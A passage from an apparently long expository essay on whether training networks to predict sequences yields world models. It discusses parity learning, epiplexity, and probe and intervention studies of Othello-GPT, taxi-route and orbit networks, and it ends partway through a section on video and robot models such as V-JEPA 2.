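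Rules that depend on fewer readings are easier to find, but finding one can still be hard even when the data contain enough information to identify it. According to *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), identifying a parity of k readings out of n takes about k log n examples in principle, but a learner that works from noisy averages over the data needs roughly nᵏ queries. For 3 readings out of 20, that is about 13 examples compared with 8,000 queries, ignoring constant factors.

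The diarist could make the rule much easier to learn by keeping a running tally, writing "odd" or "even" after each reading. Each entry in the tally depends only on the previous entry and the latest reading, so a predictor can learn the rule in small steps. The tally adds no information that isn't already in the readings, but it shows the intermediate work that finished text usually leaves out.

The diary is a more extreme case than most real ones. In real weather records, falling pressure makes rain more likely whatever the wind is doing, so a network that learns only about pressure already lowers its loss. The forecaster is also unusually bad. If the forecaster used the odd-number rule, the call would always match the outcome, and predicting the call would take exactly as much knowledge as predicting the outcome. Training on people's judgements rewards a network for modelling the world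 to the extent that those people did.

### Where real text falls

Some real text is like the forecaster's call. If a company describes every quarter as "strong", a network can predict the word without using the accounts. Other text, such as the total on an invoice, is like the outcome in the full diary, because the earlier words determine it but a reader can predict it only by working it out. A match score in a news story is more like the outcome in the shortened diary, since the story rarely contains enough to determine it. A single document often contains all three kinds of text.

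Program output can fall anywhere in this range. Finzi and colleagues tested this with cellular automata, rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. A fixed rule computes each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. They started from random rows of 64 cells, applied one rule 48 times, and trained language models to predict the final row from the starting row. Because the rule and the starting row determine the final row, the irreducible loss was zero. Under rule 15, the models quickly learned to predict almost perfectly. Under rule 30 they made no progress, and under rule 54 they kept improving with more computation. The three programs are equally short and take equally long to run, so neither length nor running time is enough to predict how much a network will learn from a program's output.

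Finzi and colleagues also applied rule 30 four times to rows of 32 cells while hiding the first h cells of each starting row from the model. The loss on the final row settled at h bits, the lowest possible. To reach that loss, the model had to work out the hidden cells from the output it had already seen. The computation needed grew exponentially with h, as it would if the model tried every possible combination of values for the hidden cells and discarded those that didn't fit. The program that generated the rows did not have to do this. Finzi and colleagues compare this to Sutskever's detective novel, since an author can choose the murderer first and plant the clues afterwards.

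Scientific writing often leaves out details a reader would need. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) applies the data-processing inequality to the chain from a data record, through a description in words, to a model's output. Suppose a record gives the hour at which rain began, all 24 hours are equally likely, and the description says only "rain at some point". A model that reads only the description can't name the correct hour more than one time in 24 on average. This position paper favours a rival kind of model, and the inequality supports its case against text less strongly than the title suggests. A table of measurements is also text, and a model that reads the table isn't limited by what a summary leaves out. The paper argues that supplying the record alongside a question improves only the accuracy of the model's input, which it treats as one of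 several problems.

Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, prove upper limits on how often any reader can recover what a speaker meant from the words alone. They divide the remaining uncertainty into a part that only the situation outside the text can resolve and a part that can't be resolved at all. One of their tests uses Mandarin, in which speakers often leave out pronouns and rely on listeners to know who they mean. More training text can't raise these limits, although it can help a model get closer to them.

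### What an accurate predictor has to keep track of

The diary also shows that a perfect predictor may need to represent little of the world. The 20 readings have 1,048,576 possible combinations, but to predict the rest of the day's entry, a predictor needs only the first reading, for the call, and whether the total is odd, for the outcome. It therefore has to distinguish only four cases. If the diarist stopped recording outcomes, it would need to distinguish only two, and training would no longer reward learning anything about rain.

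*What Is a Macrostate?* defines two histories as belonging to the same "causal state" if and only if they lead to the same probabilities for everything that might follow. Shalizi and Crutchfield (2001) proved in *Computational Mechanics* that these states are the least an optimal predictor can keep about the past. The four cases are the diary's causal states just before the call. Anything about the world that never affects later text makes no difference to these states, however important it is to the people in the diary.

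Predicting just the next token well requires even less. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) gives the example of a version of Connect 4 in which players drop disks into tall columns and a move is legal until its column is full. Suppose each column holds 100 disks and none yet contains 60. Every such board allows the same moves for the next 40 turns. A model that always allows every column will pass most tests of whether its next move is legal, even though it doesn't track the disks on the board. It fails only near the top of a column, where the number of disks determines whether a move is legal.

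A theorem about low loss therefore can't guarantee that a network models much of the world. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) shows that a small excess loss limits how much next-token information a network's summary of the text has lost. If two contexts call for different next-token probabilities and the network summarises them identically, it has to give both the same prediction, which increases its log loss. But it can give the same summary to contexts that call for the same prediction, even if they describe very different situations. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) reports that small networks trained on artificial sequences do come to represent the probabilities of different hidden states, but in those sequences the hidden states affect what comes next.

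### How weak the pressure can be

Even if a world model would lower the loss, it may lower it by too little to matter. Suppose a training set of ten trillion tokens contains one million tokens that a network can predict only by understanding some piece of physics. With that understanding, it saves 10 nats on each, which means going from a probability of about 1 in 22,000 to near certainty. The average loss falls by

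(1,000,000 × 10) / 10,000,000,000,000 = 0.000001 nats per token.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate a floor of roughly 1.5 nats per token for web text, so the gain is less than a millionth of that. A network could gain as much by saving 0.00002 nats on each occurrence of a word that makes up 5% of the text.

Common words account for much of the loss. *Paloma* (2023) found that 5% of the entries in a model's vocabulary accounted for about half the total loss. *Thinking Tokens for Language Modeling* (2024) notes that mistakes in reasoning about numbers affect a model's score much less than getting the frequencies of common words right.

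But a token can contribute a lot of loss without leaving the network much to learn. Excess loss is the more relevant measure, and networks learn the easy parts early. When *Rho-1* (2024) followed individual tokens during further training on mathematical text, 51% had low loss throughout and only 26% showed a notable improvement. As a network runs out of easy improvements, rare and difficult tokens account for a larger share of the improvement that remains. They may also matter out of proportion to their number. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites a measurement by Fang and colleagues that classed 9% of tokens as key. A model's loss on those tokens closely tracked its performance on tasks, while its loss on the other 91% had almost no relation to performance.

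The calculation also assumes that the physics helps with only the million tokens. Many rare cases may share one skill. A network that learns to add can use addition on invoices, league tables and people's ages, even though any particular sum may never appear twice. If a skill helps with one token in a thousand and reduces the loss by 0.1 nats each time, the average loss falls by 0.0001 nats, a hundred times more than in the physics example. In the diary, memorising the outcome for every possible set of readings would take about a million bits, while the odd-number rule can be stated in one sentence and works every day.

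*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) turns the idea of separate skills into a theory of how networks improve. As *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) summarises it, the theory assumes that skills are distinct, that they reduce the loss by different amounts, and that how often they are useful follows a power law, with a few common skills and many rare ones. Larger networks and longer training then allow rarer skills to be learned. The original paper tested this on an artificial dataset of many separate parity problems, some much more common than others. Networks learned each problem rather suddenly, but the average loss fell smoothly because many of these improvements overlapped. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) later tested the theory and found that its predictions didn't match exactly. With the best training settings, loss tended to fall faster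 with scale than predicted.

If the theory is roughly right for language, whether a network learns a piece of physics depends on how often the skill behind it is useful, not on how many times a particular experiment appears. The artificial problems can't show how widely real skills are shared, because each problem had its own rule. Arithmetic is useful in many kinds of text, but it is much less clear that many texts depend on the behaviour of one unusual alloy.

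### Structure and noise for a limited learner

The diary and the cellular automata both contain regularities that some learners can use and others can't. Finzi and colleagues propose a measure that takes this into account, which they call epiplexity. Take all the programs that can assign probabilities to some data X within a time limit T, and find the program P* that minimises

length of P + average log loss of P on X,

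with both measured in bits. The length of P* is the epiplexity, or the amount of structure that a learner with this time limit can use. The log loss of P* is the time-bounded entropy, or the part of the data that still looks random to such a learner.

Coin tosses have high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, because a very short program predicts them as well as anything can. More surprisingly, the same is true of the output of a secure pseudorandom number generator, which stretches a short random seed into a long sequence. A million-bit output from a 256-bit seed contains at most 256 bits of information in Shannon's sense. But under standard cryptographic assumptions, Finzi and colleagues prove that nearly all of the million bits look random to any learner with a realistic time limit, and that such a learner finds almost no structure in them. Yudkowsky's list of products and primes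 is similarly hard to predict, so training a network on more such text would teach it very little.

To estimate epiplexity, Finzi and colleagues train networks and record how the loss falls. The area between the loss curve and its final level gives a rough estimate. Rule 15 scores low because the loss drops almost immediately, and rule 30 scores low because the loss never drops. Rule 54 scores high because the models keep learning. The estimate can disagree with the formal definition when the data follow a parity rule. A program that checks for an odd number of 1s is short and fast, so the rule counts as usable structure under the formal definition, but a network that never learns the rule will have a flat loss curve and an estimate near zero.

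The order of a text affects how much structure a learner extracts. Finzi and colleagues trained models on human chess games in two formats. One listed the moves and then the final position, which a reader can work out from the moves. The other gave the final position first, so the model had to infer the moves that might have led to it. With enough computation, the second format produced a higher loss and a higher epiplexity, a measure of the structure a model extracts. After further training, the position-first models were also much better at judging which side was ahead, and about equally good at chess puzzles. A higher loss can therefore go with more learning, and two models with the same loss on different texts may have learned very different amounts.

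A predictor's limits may also lead it to learn useful concepts. In another experiment with rule 54, a model with plenty of computation did best by working out each intermediate row, which takes only a simple rule. Below a certain level of computation, models did better by predicting the final row directly. Finzi and colleagues think these models learned to recognise patterns that travel across the rows and to predict what happens when the patterns collide. If so, the models had to learn more than the rule that generated the data. Similarly, a network that can't simulate the atmosphere may predict the weather better by modelling fronts and storms than by modelling molecules.

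Epiplexity can't be used to determine whether a network models the world or the people who wrote its training text, because it counts both the behaviour of storms and a forecaster's habits as structure. Finzi and colleagues also warn that structure learned from one dataset may be irrelevant to another task. The measure is also hard to use as a training target because, as *Compositional Objectives* (2026) points out, existing ways of estimating it don't provide a low-compute signal for each batch of data.

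### A theorem about agents

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that certain systems must contain a world model in the strong sense, but the proof concerns systems that act. The agent in the proof can see the complete state of its environment and chooses actions to reach the goals it receives. A goal may consist of several steps or offer a choice between two sequences of steps. For example, a maintenance robot might be given the goal of either repairing a machine or fetching an engineer.

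The robot's choice reveals which option gives it the better chance of success. By offering carefully designed choices and noting where the agent switches from one option to the other, an investigator can estimate the probability that a given action leads from one state to another. Suppose the true probability is p, the agent handles goals of up to n steps, and its chance of success is always at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. Then the error in the estimate is at most

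√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For an event with a probability of 0.5 and an agent that handles 201 steps perfectly, the error is at most 0.05. If the agent achieves only half the best possible success rate, the limit is still about 0.07. The investigator needs only the agent's choices, so those choices must contain a fairly accurate model of how the environment changes. Rare events are an exception, because the limit for the perfect 201-step agent is about 0.01 when the event's probability is also 0.01, so the agent could behave as if the event never happened.

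Richens and colleagues also prove that when an agent's goals concern only the immediate result of its next action, it can act perfectly without its choices revealing anything about these probabilities. It can know which action is best without knowing how likely that action is to work.

Neither theorem applies to a system that only predicts text, because it has no goals and its predictions don't affect what happens next. Next-token prediction may need a world model even though the short-sighted agent doesn't, because a predictor has to produce probabilities rather than just a choice. If its training text consisted of complete logs of states, actions and results, a perfect predictor's probabilities for the results would match the environment's. Ordinary text doesn't contain such complete records, which is why the missing readings in the diary matter.

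The theorem does apply to an agent run by a language model if the agent meets the theorem's conditions. Richens and colleagues assumed a fully visible environment and an agent that makes no random choices. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions and requires less generality of the agent. Requiring good performance at every goal is still unrealistic. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that an imperfect agent of a simple kind will fall below any fixed standard on some sufficiently long goal. It also shows how to draw conclusions about individual steps from the goals that depend on them. An agent that reliably completes web purchases must have a good model of steps such as logging in and submitting the order, but it can be completely wrong about parts of the site that its successful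 purchases never depend on.

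## What has been found inside models trained to predict sequences

Researchers can examine networks trained only to predict sequences to see whether they contain a model of the world, which no theorem guarantees. Most have used games, street maps or simulated planets instead of ordinary text, because they then know exactly what a correct model would contain.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and one the player already has, and the trapped discs then change colour. The model, Othello-GPT, received each game only as a list of the squares played. The list did not state the colours of the discs, which squares were next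 to each other, or that there was a board.

After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. It could not have done this by memorising games, because another copy, trained without any of the games that began on C5, one of the four possible opening squares, still made an illegal top prediction only 0.02% of the time. *Representation in large language models* (2025), a philosophy paper, argues that this makes it implausible that the network relied on a look-up table.

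To find out what it was doing instead, Li and colleagues used probes, which are small separate models trained to recover some fact from a network's activations. Their probes classified each square as empty, black or white from the activations after a partial game. At the best layer, they got only 1.7% of squares wrong.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. The same kind of probe got about three-quarters of the squares right on an untrained network. That network could not have been using the board for anything, but its random processing had preserved some information about the moves. Even in a trained network, a probe may pick up information that doesn't affect the output.

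Li and colleagues therefore changed the activations to see if the predictions would change too. They adjusted the activations until the probe's output for one square changed, for example from white to black, and then continued the network's computation. They had to repeat the change in several layers, because later layers partly restored the original board from the list of moves. They compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when the researchers didn't change the activations. The method worked just as well on boards that no legal game could produce.

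This is strong evidence of a world model in the weak sense, because the network represents something the text never mentions and uses it to make predictions. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025), which applies the approach to poker, reports that later work on chess reached similar conclusions.

### Maps and dates in language models

Othello-GPT was trained on lists of moves, whereas Llama 2 is a family of language models trained on ordinary text. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) gave Llama 2 models the names of nearly 40,000 places, such as "Los Angeles" and "Caspian Sea", and trained linear probes to recover each place's latitude and longitude from the models' activations. They did the same for dates, using historical figures, news headlines, and songs, books and films.

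The probes' scores are R² values, which are 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always giving the average. For the largest model, the probes scored 0.91 on places around the world and 0.84 on the years in which historical figures died, but only 0.36 on places within New York City, many of which are obscure. Nonlinear probes did hardly any better, though *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) has since searched the smallest model for curved representations of the same places and dates.

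The probe, rather than the model, might have supplied part of the map. If the model recorded only which country each place is in, a probe could learn to output 46 degrees north for France and 36 for Japan, which would put every town near the middle of its country. To test for this, Gurnee and Tegmark left one country at a time out of the probe's training data and then used the probe to locate places in that country. The average error rose from 7% to 16%, where chance is 50%. The probes tended to put the missing countries in the right direction but not in the right place. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model had learned coordinates of its own, and they accept that it might instead record a hierarchy of regions.

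They also intervened on individual neurons and took the results as strong evidence that the model uses these features. They don't claim that a map amounts to a model of causes and changes. A map may require little more than knowing which names occur together, since the fixed word vectors that Barenholtz examined contain much of the same information.

### A street map that could not exist

A network can pass the usual tests and still behave as if its model were wrong. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, the 2024 paper with the Connect 4 example, trained networks on millions of taxi routes among Manhattan's 4,580 intersections. Each route gave the origin, the destination and then a list of compass directions. One network learned from shortest routes, a second from routes that would be shortest if street lengths were slightly different, and a third from random walks.

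Nearly every turn the networks predicted was legal. The first network found the true shortest route on 97% of new trips. For all three networks, a linear probe could recover the taxi's current intersection more than 90% of the time.

The researchers then tested whether the networks treated different routes to the same place as equivalent. If two taxis are at the same corner and have the same destination, the same onward routes are open to both, however each got there. On a scale from 0 to 1, the first two networks scored 0.10 and 0.05, and the random-walk network scored 0.50.

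They also drew the street map implied by the random-walk network's routes. The map included flyovers and streets that ran in impossible directions, such as one labelled north-west that headed east. Occasional errors could not account for this, because when the researchers added errors at the same rate to routes from the true map, the reconstructed map was much closer to the real one.

The networks produced fewer valid routes when the researchers forced detours, sometimes replacing a network's chosen turn with the legal turn it had ranked lowest. Replacing 1% of turns cut the shortest-route network's proportion of valid routes from 99% to 66%, and replacing 10% cut it to 6%. The random-walk network was much less affected, and about half its routes were still valid with three-quarters of its turns replaced.

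### An accurate map and a lost taxi

*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) repeated the taxi experiment with 48-layer networks and found that the extra depth substantially improved performance. It also kept the test trips within the range of the training trips, so that a failure to plan a long journey would not be mistaken for a faulty map.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) argue in *World Modeling in Transformers* that the original random-walk network contains an accurate map of Manhattan but sometimes fails to track the taxi's position on it. They averaged the network's activations at each intersection to find a pattern for each one. They could then, in effect, move the taxi by subtracting the pattern for its current intersection and adding the pattern for another. They chose pairs of intersections that were each one turn from the destination but required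 different turns. In a sample of 200 cases, the network switched to the correct new turn 93% of the time, compared with 8% when they used the patterns of random intersections.

They also found the streets in the network. When they inserted the pattern for an intersection and gave the network a move, the pattern for the correct next intersection grew the most for 77% of streets and was among the five that grew most for 93%.

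The network represents more than 4,500 intersections in a small part of its activations, so their patterns overlap. When the signal for the taxi's true position is weak, the pattern for another intersection can dominate and raise the probability of a turn that is legal there but not where the taxi is. The overlap causes fewer errors than it otherwise would because intersections with the same legal turns have similar patterns. Errors become more likely when the taxi has already made many moves and is still far from its destination. This combination almost never occurred in training, where rides started about 9 moves from their destination. The trips used to draw the impossible map typically started 32 moves away.

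If the network's only problem is that it fails to track its location, correcting its record of that location should help. Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the pattern for the correct intersection after every move, and the proportion of map-drawing rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. On the hardest detour test, however, the success rate rose only from 63% to 72%, which removed about a quarter of the failures. Either the correction was imperfect or the network has other problems too.

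Beckmann and colleagues also examined the two networks trained on more sensible routes, and found much less of a map.

| Training routes | Intersections a probe reads reliably | Street connections a probe reads correctly | Success on the hardest detour test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 12.7% | 23.5% | 0.0% |
| Shortest with altered street lengths | 17.1% | 12.2% | 0.2% |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 89.2% | 63.1% |

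The first column is stricter than the earlier study's probe test, because an intersection counts only if the probe identifies it at least 90% of the time. The new findings therefore overturn the earlier conclusion for the random-walk network but support it for the other two. Those two networks track the direction of the destination, which may be much of what they need to find short routes.

*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* proposes also training a network to predict its own next internal state. In Beckmann and colleagues' tests on smaller random-walk networks, this training let a probe read 95% of street connections, up from 82%. The detour score barely changed, so improving the map did little to help the network use it.

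### Orbits without the law of gravity

Probes can lead to different conclusions about the same network. Li and colleagues' linear probes got at least 20% of Othello squares wrong, but Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that the network's board representation was linear. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, note that the result depends on whether the researcher labels the pieces as black and white or according to whose turn it is. They therefore tested how a network adapts to new tasks, reasoning that a network with the right model of the world should need few new examples.

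They trained a network on 10 million simulated solar systems, each written as a sequence of positions. Its predictions of where the planets would go next were nearly perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further on examples of the gravitational force on each planet. Newton's law makes this force proportional to

m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, and r is the distance between them. The network's force predictions were poor, even for our own solar system. A program then searched for formulas to fit its predictions for five different samples of solar systems. It found five different formulas, one of which was cos(cos(2.19m₁)). When the researchers gave a simple model the true positions, velocities and masses, the program recovered Newton's law every time.

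Part of this test required information that the orbits barely contain. A planet is so much lighter than its sun that its mass hardly affects its path, so learning the mass would hardly have improved the network's predictions during training. But this can't explain the whole failure. For our solar system, the researchers scaled the forces in each sequence so that the masses cancelled out, and the predictions were still poor. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and again recovered a nonsensical formula.

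Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace part of the problem to the format of the data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 tokens, and a network starts training with no information that token 3,500 is next to token 3,501. Liu and colleagues found that, after training, the network's tokens still reflected the true coordinates only roughly (R² = 0.86), which makes distances hard to calculate. They trained new networks on ordinary numbers instead, and added noise to the earlier positions so that the networks learned to tolerate their own small errors.

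A network that could read 100 earlier positions learned to treat orbits as ellipses, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler had done before Newton. Linear probes recovered the dimensions of each ellipse almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.998, but reached only about 0.9 for the forces. When the network could read only the last two positions, the probes reached 0.999 for the forces and about 0.9 for the ellipses.

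The force result is weaker evidence of a world model than it seems. Over a short interval, the force on a planet is roughly proportional to the change in its velocity, which anyone can calculate from three successive positions. A network that accurately predicts the third position from the first two therefore almost has to encode the force. The definition of a world model in the weak sense excludes cases like this.

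The network that used ellipses predicted orbits more accurately than the one that used forces, so describing the orbits worked better than modelling the mechanism that produces them. An ellipse is enough to predict the orbit of a planet that nothing disturbs. Newton's law would help more if something disturbed the planet, such as a passing star, but the training data included no such cases.

### Tests on large language models

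The taxi and orbit networks are small, and each was trained on only one kind of sequence. There is less evidence of this kind about large language models. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* tested several of them on puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer. But when two sets of clues left exactly the same seating arrangements possible, it often gave different answers about which further clues were allowed, and it scored only 0.21 for consistency. Models have improved greatly since then, and answers alone don't show whether GPT-4 represented the arrangements wrongly or failed to use a correct representation.

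*A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) cites earlier work in which language models were poor at predicting which actions were possible and what effects they would have. The paper itself found that models partly recovered the rules of planning problems after further training on carefully chosen data. Lepori and colleagues (2026), cited by Beckmann and colleagues, found that language models can form a representation from a prompt and then fail to use it. This failure resembles the taxi network's, but it occurred in models trained on human text.

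### A patchwork of rules or a partial model

On one reading, these networks contain a patchwork of local rules. Vafa and colleagues cite two 2024 studies that found a "bag of heuristics", or collection of rules of thumb, in networks trained on Othello and arithmetic. Their own results support this reading too. They tested a transformer, the type of network used in most language models, on whether it treated two lists of Othello moves alike when both led to the same board. A transformer trained on Othello moves scored 0.703, no better than an untrained one, which scored 0.708. When they trained another type of network to reconstruct the board, it often got some discs wrong but still got the set of legal moves right. It had apparently kept little more of the board than it needed to predict the next move.

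On the other reading, the networks have a real but incomplete model of the world and sometimes fail to use it. The best evidence for this comes from the interventions, where changing one disc or moving the taxi changed the predictions as the rules of Othello or the street layout required. This is hard to explain if the network was only matching recent moves to likely next ones. The grouping by legal moves doesn't count against this reading, because Beckmann and colleagues found it in the same network as the accurate map.

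For Othello and the taxis, both readings may be right. A network can work out the board position accurately using hundreds of separate rules that each cover a few squares, and a street map is itself a long list of local facts. The orbits are a better test because one short law covers every case, and the original network did not learn that law.

Training data made a large difference. A version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games instead of random ones had an illegal top prediction 5% of the time. The taxi study also forced unusual Othello moves on both versions. The one trained on random games kept playing almost perfectly, while the championship version failed immediately. This may be because the championship data contained only about 140,000 games. Size is a less convincing explanation for the taxi results, because the network trained on 31 million nearly shortest routes did about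 as badly as the one trained on 2.9 million shortest routes. Good players avoid most legal positions and sensible drivers avoid roundabout routes, so their choices reveal less about the rules of the game or the layout of the streets than random choices would.

### What carries over to human text

People also write with a purpose, which makes their text more like the championship games and shortest routes than the random games and routes. They rarely state obvious facts, such as that a fridge won't fit in an apple. This is a reason to expect gaps in what a network learns from text, especially about situations people don't bother to describe. But human text is far more varied than taxi routes, and it includes accidents, mistakes and experiments that show what happens when things go differently.

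A more basic difference is that most of the sequences in these experiments came from rules or simulators. The list of planetary positions, for example, didn't depend on a forecaster's opinion. The sequences are therefore closer to outcome text than to judgement text. Some are especially favourable, such as a list of Othello moves, which completely determines the board, just as the 20 readings in the diary determined whether it rained. The experiments show that next-token prediction can produce a model of something the text never describes, as Sutskever's argument requires. They don't show whether a network trained on weather bulletins would model the rain or the forecaster's judgement.

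Gurnee and Tegmark's maps are better evidence on this question, because people wrote the text Llama 2 learned from. But people are usually right about where cities are, so a map of the world looks much the same as a map of what people believe about it. A better test would use places whose locations people often get wrong. Many people think Reno is east of San Diego, because Nevada is east of California, but Reno is further west. A probe that put Reno to the east would suggest that the network had learned the common belief, while one that put it to the west would suggest that it had relied more on the coordinates and directions in its training text.

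## Whether the difference explains why text models came before video and robot models

In the Othello and taxi experiments, researchers turned the world into short lists of symbols before training the networks. A camera records everything in view, and Levine thinks this is why networks that learn from video have achieved less than language models. If he is right, networks should have difficulty extracting general rules from video and should do better when people supply them with concepts. Experiments have tested both predictions, but text models could also have come first for reasons unrelated to how people describe the world.

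### Bouncing balls

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, trained video generators on simulated films of balls that roll at a constant speed, collide or fall. Each network was given the first three frames, which are enough to work out a ball's speed, and generated the rest. The researchers then measured the ball's speed in the generated film. When a rolling ball's size and speed were within the training range, a network with 310 million parameters had an average error of 0.012 in the simulator's units, close to the 0.010 that the same measurement gives on a perfect film. Outside the range, the error was 0.427, and neither a hundred times as much data nor a larger network reliably reduced it.

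A ball that nothing disturbs keeps its speed, which is one of the simplest physical laws. The networks seem to have copied similar training examples instead of learning it. A network trained only on very slow and very fast balls tended to slow down or speed up a ball that started at medium speed. Another network was trained on red balls and blue squares. In 1,400 tests with the colours swapped, it always turned blue balls into squares and red squares into balls, although no object in its training films had changed shape.

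This is weaker evidence for Levine than it looks, because the films contained almost nothing except a few coloured shapes on a plain background. Details like clouds and gravel therefore can't explain the networks' failure. The orbit network that Vafa and colleagues tested received its planets' positions as numbers, and it didn't learn the law of gravity either. Kang and colleagues also cite earlier work in which language models did arithmetic by imitating training examples. Copying the nearest training example seems to be a weakness of networks whatever data they learn from.

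A second experiment fits Levine's argument better. The researchers made films in which four objects out of eight possible kinds fall and collide, which allows 70 combinations. People judged 67% of a network's films of new combinations physically implausible when it had trained on 6 combinations, and 10% when it had trained on 60. The number of training films also rose tenfold, so variety may not explain all of the improvement. Kang and colleagues conclude that variety matters a great deal, and that video is much harder to cover than language because speeds, camera angles and backgrounds all vary continuously. "The ball rolled slowly to the wall" describes many different films. Its writer has left out the differences between them, while a video network has to learn from examples which differences it can ignore.

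Later video generators are far more realistic, but the survey *World Models* (2026) describes a similar limitation. They reproduce regularities such as falling objects and flowing liquids, but nothing forces them to obey physical laws. The survey leaves open whether a network can learn how the world responds by watching video alone or also has to act.

### Adding text to vision

If text contains useful distinctions that images lack, training on both should help more with images than with text. Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), at Meta and New York University, found roughly this pattern in *Beyond Language Modeling*. They trained networks from scratch so that no ability could carry over from an existing language model. The networks learned to predict the next token of text and to produce pictures and video frames by removing noise from them.

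Adding text to a fixed amount of visual data consistently improved the generated pictures, but adding visual data made little difference to text prediction. In the largest comparison, joint training lowered the log loss on web text by about 0.02 nats per token in one type of network and raised it by about the same amount in another. But the benefit to pictures may not come from knowledge of the world. In the tests, the network has to generate a picture that matches a written description, and Tong and colleagues think a network that reads better simply follows the description better.

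A navigation test gave a different result. The network saw four frames from a robot's camera and a proposed movement, and it had to predict the next view. A program then used these predictions to plan a route. The researchers started with 50 billion tokens of navigation data and added another 50 billion tokens of various kinds. Ordinary video improved the routes most. Text helped less than video but more than additional navigation data. In other runs, each with 200 billion tokens, performance was already competitive when navigation data made up only 1% of the total.

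Training on video therefore helped more than training on text in predicting what a moving camera will see. But a separate network, SigLIP 2, converted every frame into features before the main network received it, and it had learned those features from pictures with captions. So human descriptions had some influence even on the runs that added only video.

### Robots that start from language

Robot developers have relied on human descriptions more openly. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) describes the usual approach, which is to take a model already trained on pictures and text and train it further to output movements. Physical Intelligence, the company Levine co-founded, builds its π series of controllers this way.

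Levine told Patel that such models give a robot common sense, by which he means reasonable guesses about mistakes it has never made. A model that reads a "slippery floor" sign can guess what will happen to someone who walks there. He said researchers had basically no idea how to achieve this five years earlier. He also said that when his team trained a controller called π0.5, people first operated the robot remotely so that it could copy their movements. Once it was competent enough, they could improve it just by standing beside it and saying things like "put the cup in the sink".

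This is a fairly direct case of human concepts helping a machine that acts in the physical world, though Levine didn't give a controlled comparison. The instructions also work only because the robot already knows how to pick up a cup. *GroundingPI* (2026) reports that training a model to point at objects improves its later learning of movements, because pointing identifies where to act. *PhysVista* (2026) tested vision-language models on videos of physical events and found them good at recognising what a scene contains but less complete in their physical reasoning. Language seems to help robots more with choosing an action and an object than with predicting how the object will move.

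### Learning what to ignore

A network can also learn for itself which details to leave out. Meta's V-JEPA 2, which Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) describe in *V-JEPA 2*, watches videos with parts hidden. It predicts a numerical summary of each hidden part instead of the pixels, so it can represent the path of a moving object without predicting the position of every blade of grass. In simplified form, training minimises

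|P(E(x), m) − Ē(y)|.

Here x is the video with parts hidden, y is the complete video, and m marks the positions of the hidden parts. E is the network that produces the summaries, and P predicts the missing ones. If E gave every video the same summary, the predictions would be perfect but useless. To prevent this, the targets come from Ē, which is a slowly changing average of earlier versions of E and which the loss cannot adjust directly. A text predictor doesn't have this problem, because its targets are words that someone has already written.

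V-JEPA 2 learned from more than a million hours of internet video without captions. The researchers then used less than 62 hours of robot video to train a second network to predict how V-JEPA 2's summary of a scene changes when a robot arm moves. To plan, a program uses this network to predict the results of many possible movements and chooses the one whose predicted summary is closest to the summary of a goal picture.

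Assran and colleagues tried this on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. In one laboratory they also tested Octo, which had learned to copy movements from over a million robot recordings, and Cosmos, a video generator they had adapted for planning. The table shows how often each system succeeded in that laboratory, mostly out of ten attempts.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo | Cosmos |
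|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Grasp a cup | 60% | 10% | 0% |
| Grasp a box | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 10% | 0% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 50% | 10% | 0% |

Cosmos took four minutes to choose each movement, while V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds despite considering ten times as many options. Ten attempts are too few to draw firm conclusions from the smaller differences. The researchers also helped V-JEPA 2 by giving it pictures of the intermediate steps in the pick-and-place tasks and by trying several camera positions by hand before choosing one that worked.

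The two systems also differ in ways other than whether they predict pixels, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of predicting pixels. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) cites more specific evidence from a study of the features inside several video models. Features were useful for choosing actions when the models had learned them by predicting what comes next, and their usefulness did not come from reconstructing the image. *MORE* (2026) reports that V-JEPA 2.1, a newer version of the approach, captures finer detail in space and time.

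These results support Levine's view that irrelevant detail is an obstacle, but they also show that a network can remove much of it without using text. People still helped, though less obviously. Much of the video came from YouTube, including tutorials, in which someone has pointed the camera at what matters. The researchers also selected YouTube scenes that resembled existing collections of human activities, which raised a smaller model's average score on recognition tests by 1.4 points. A million hours of video from a camera fixed on one street would probably have been much less useful.

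### Veo 3 and control through video

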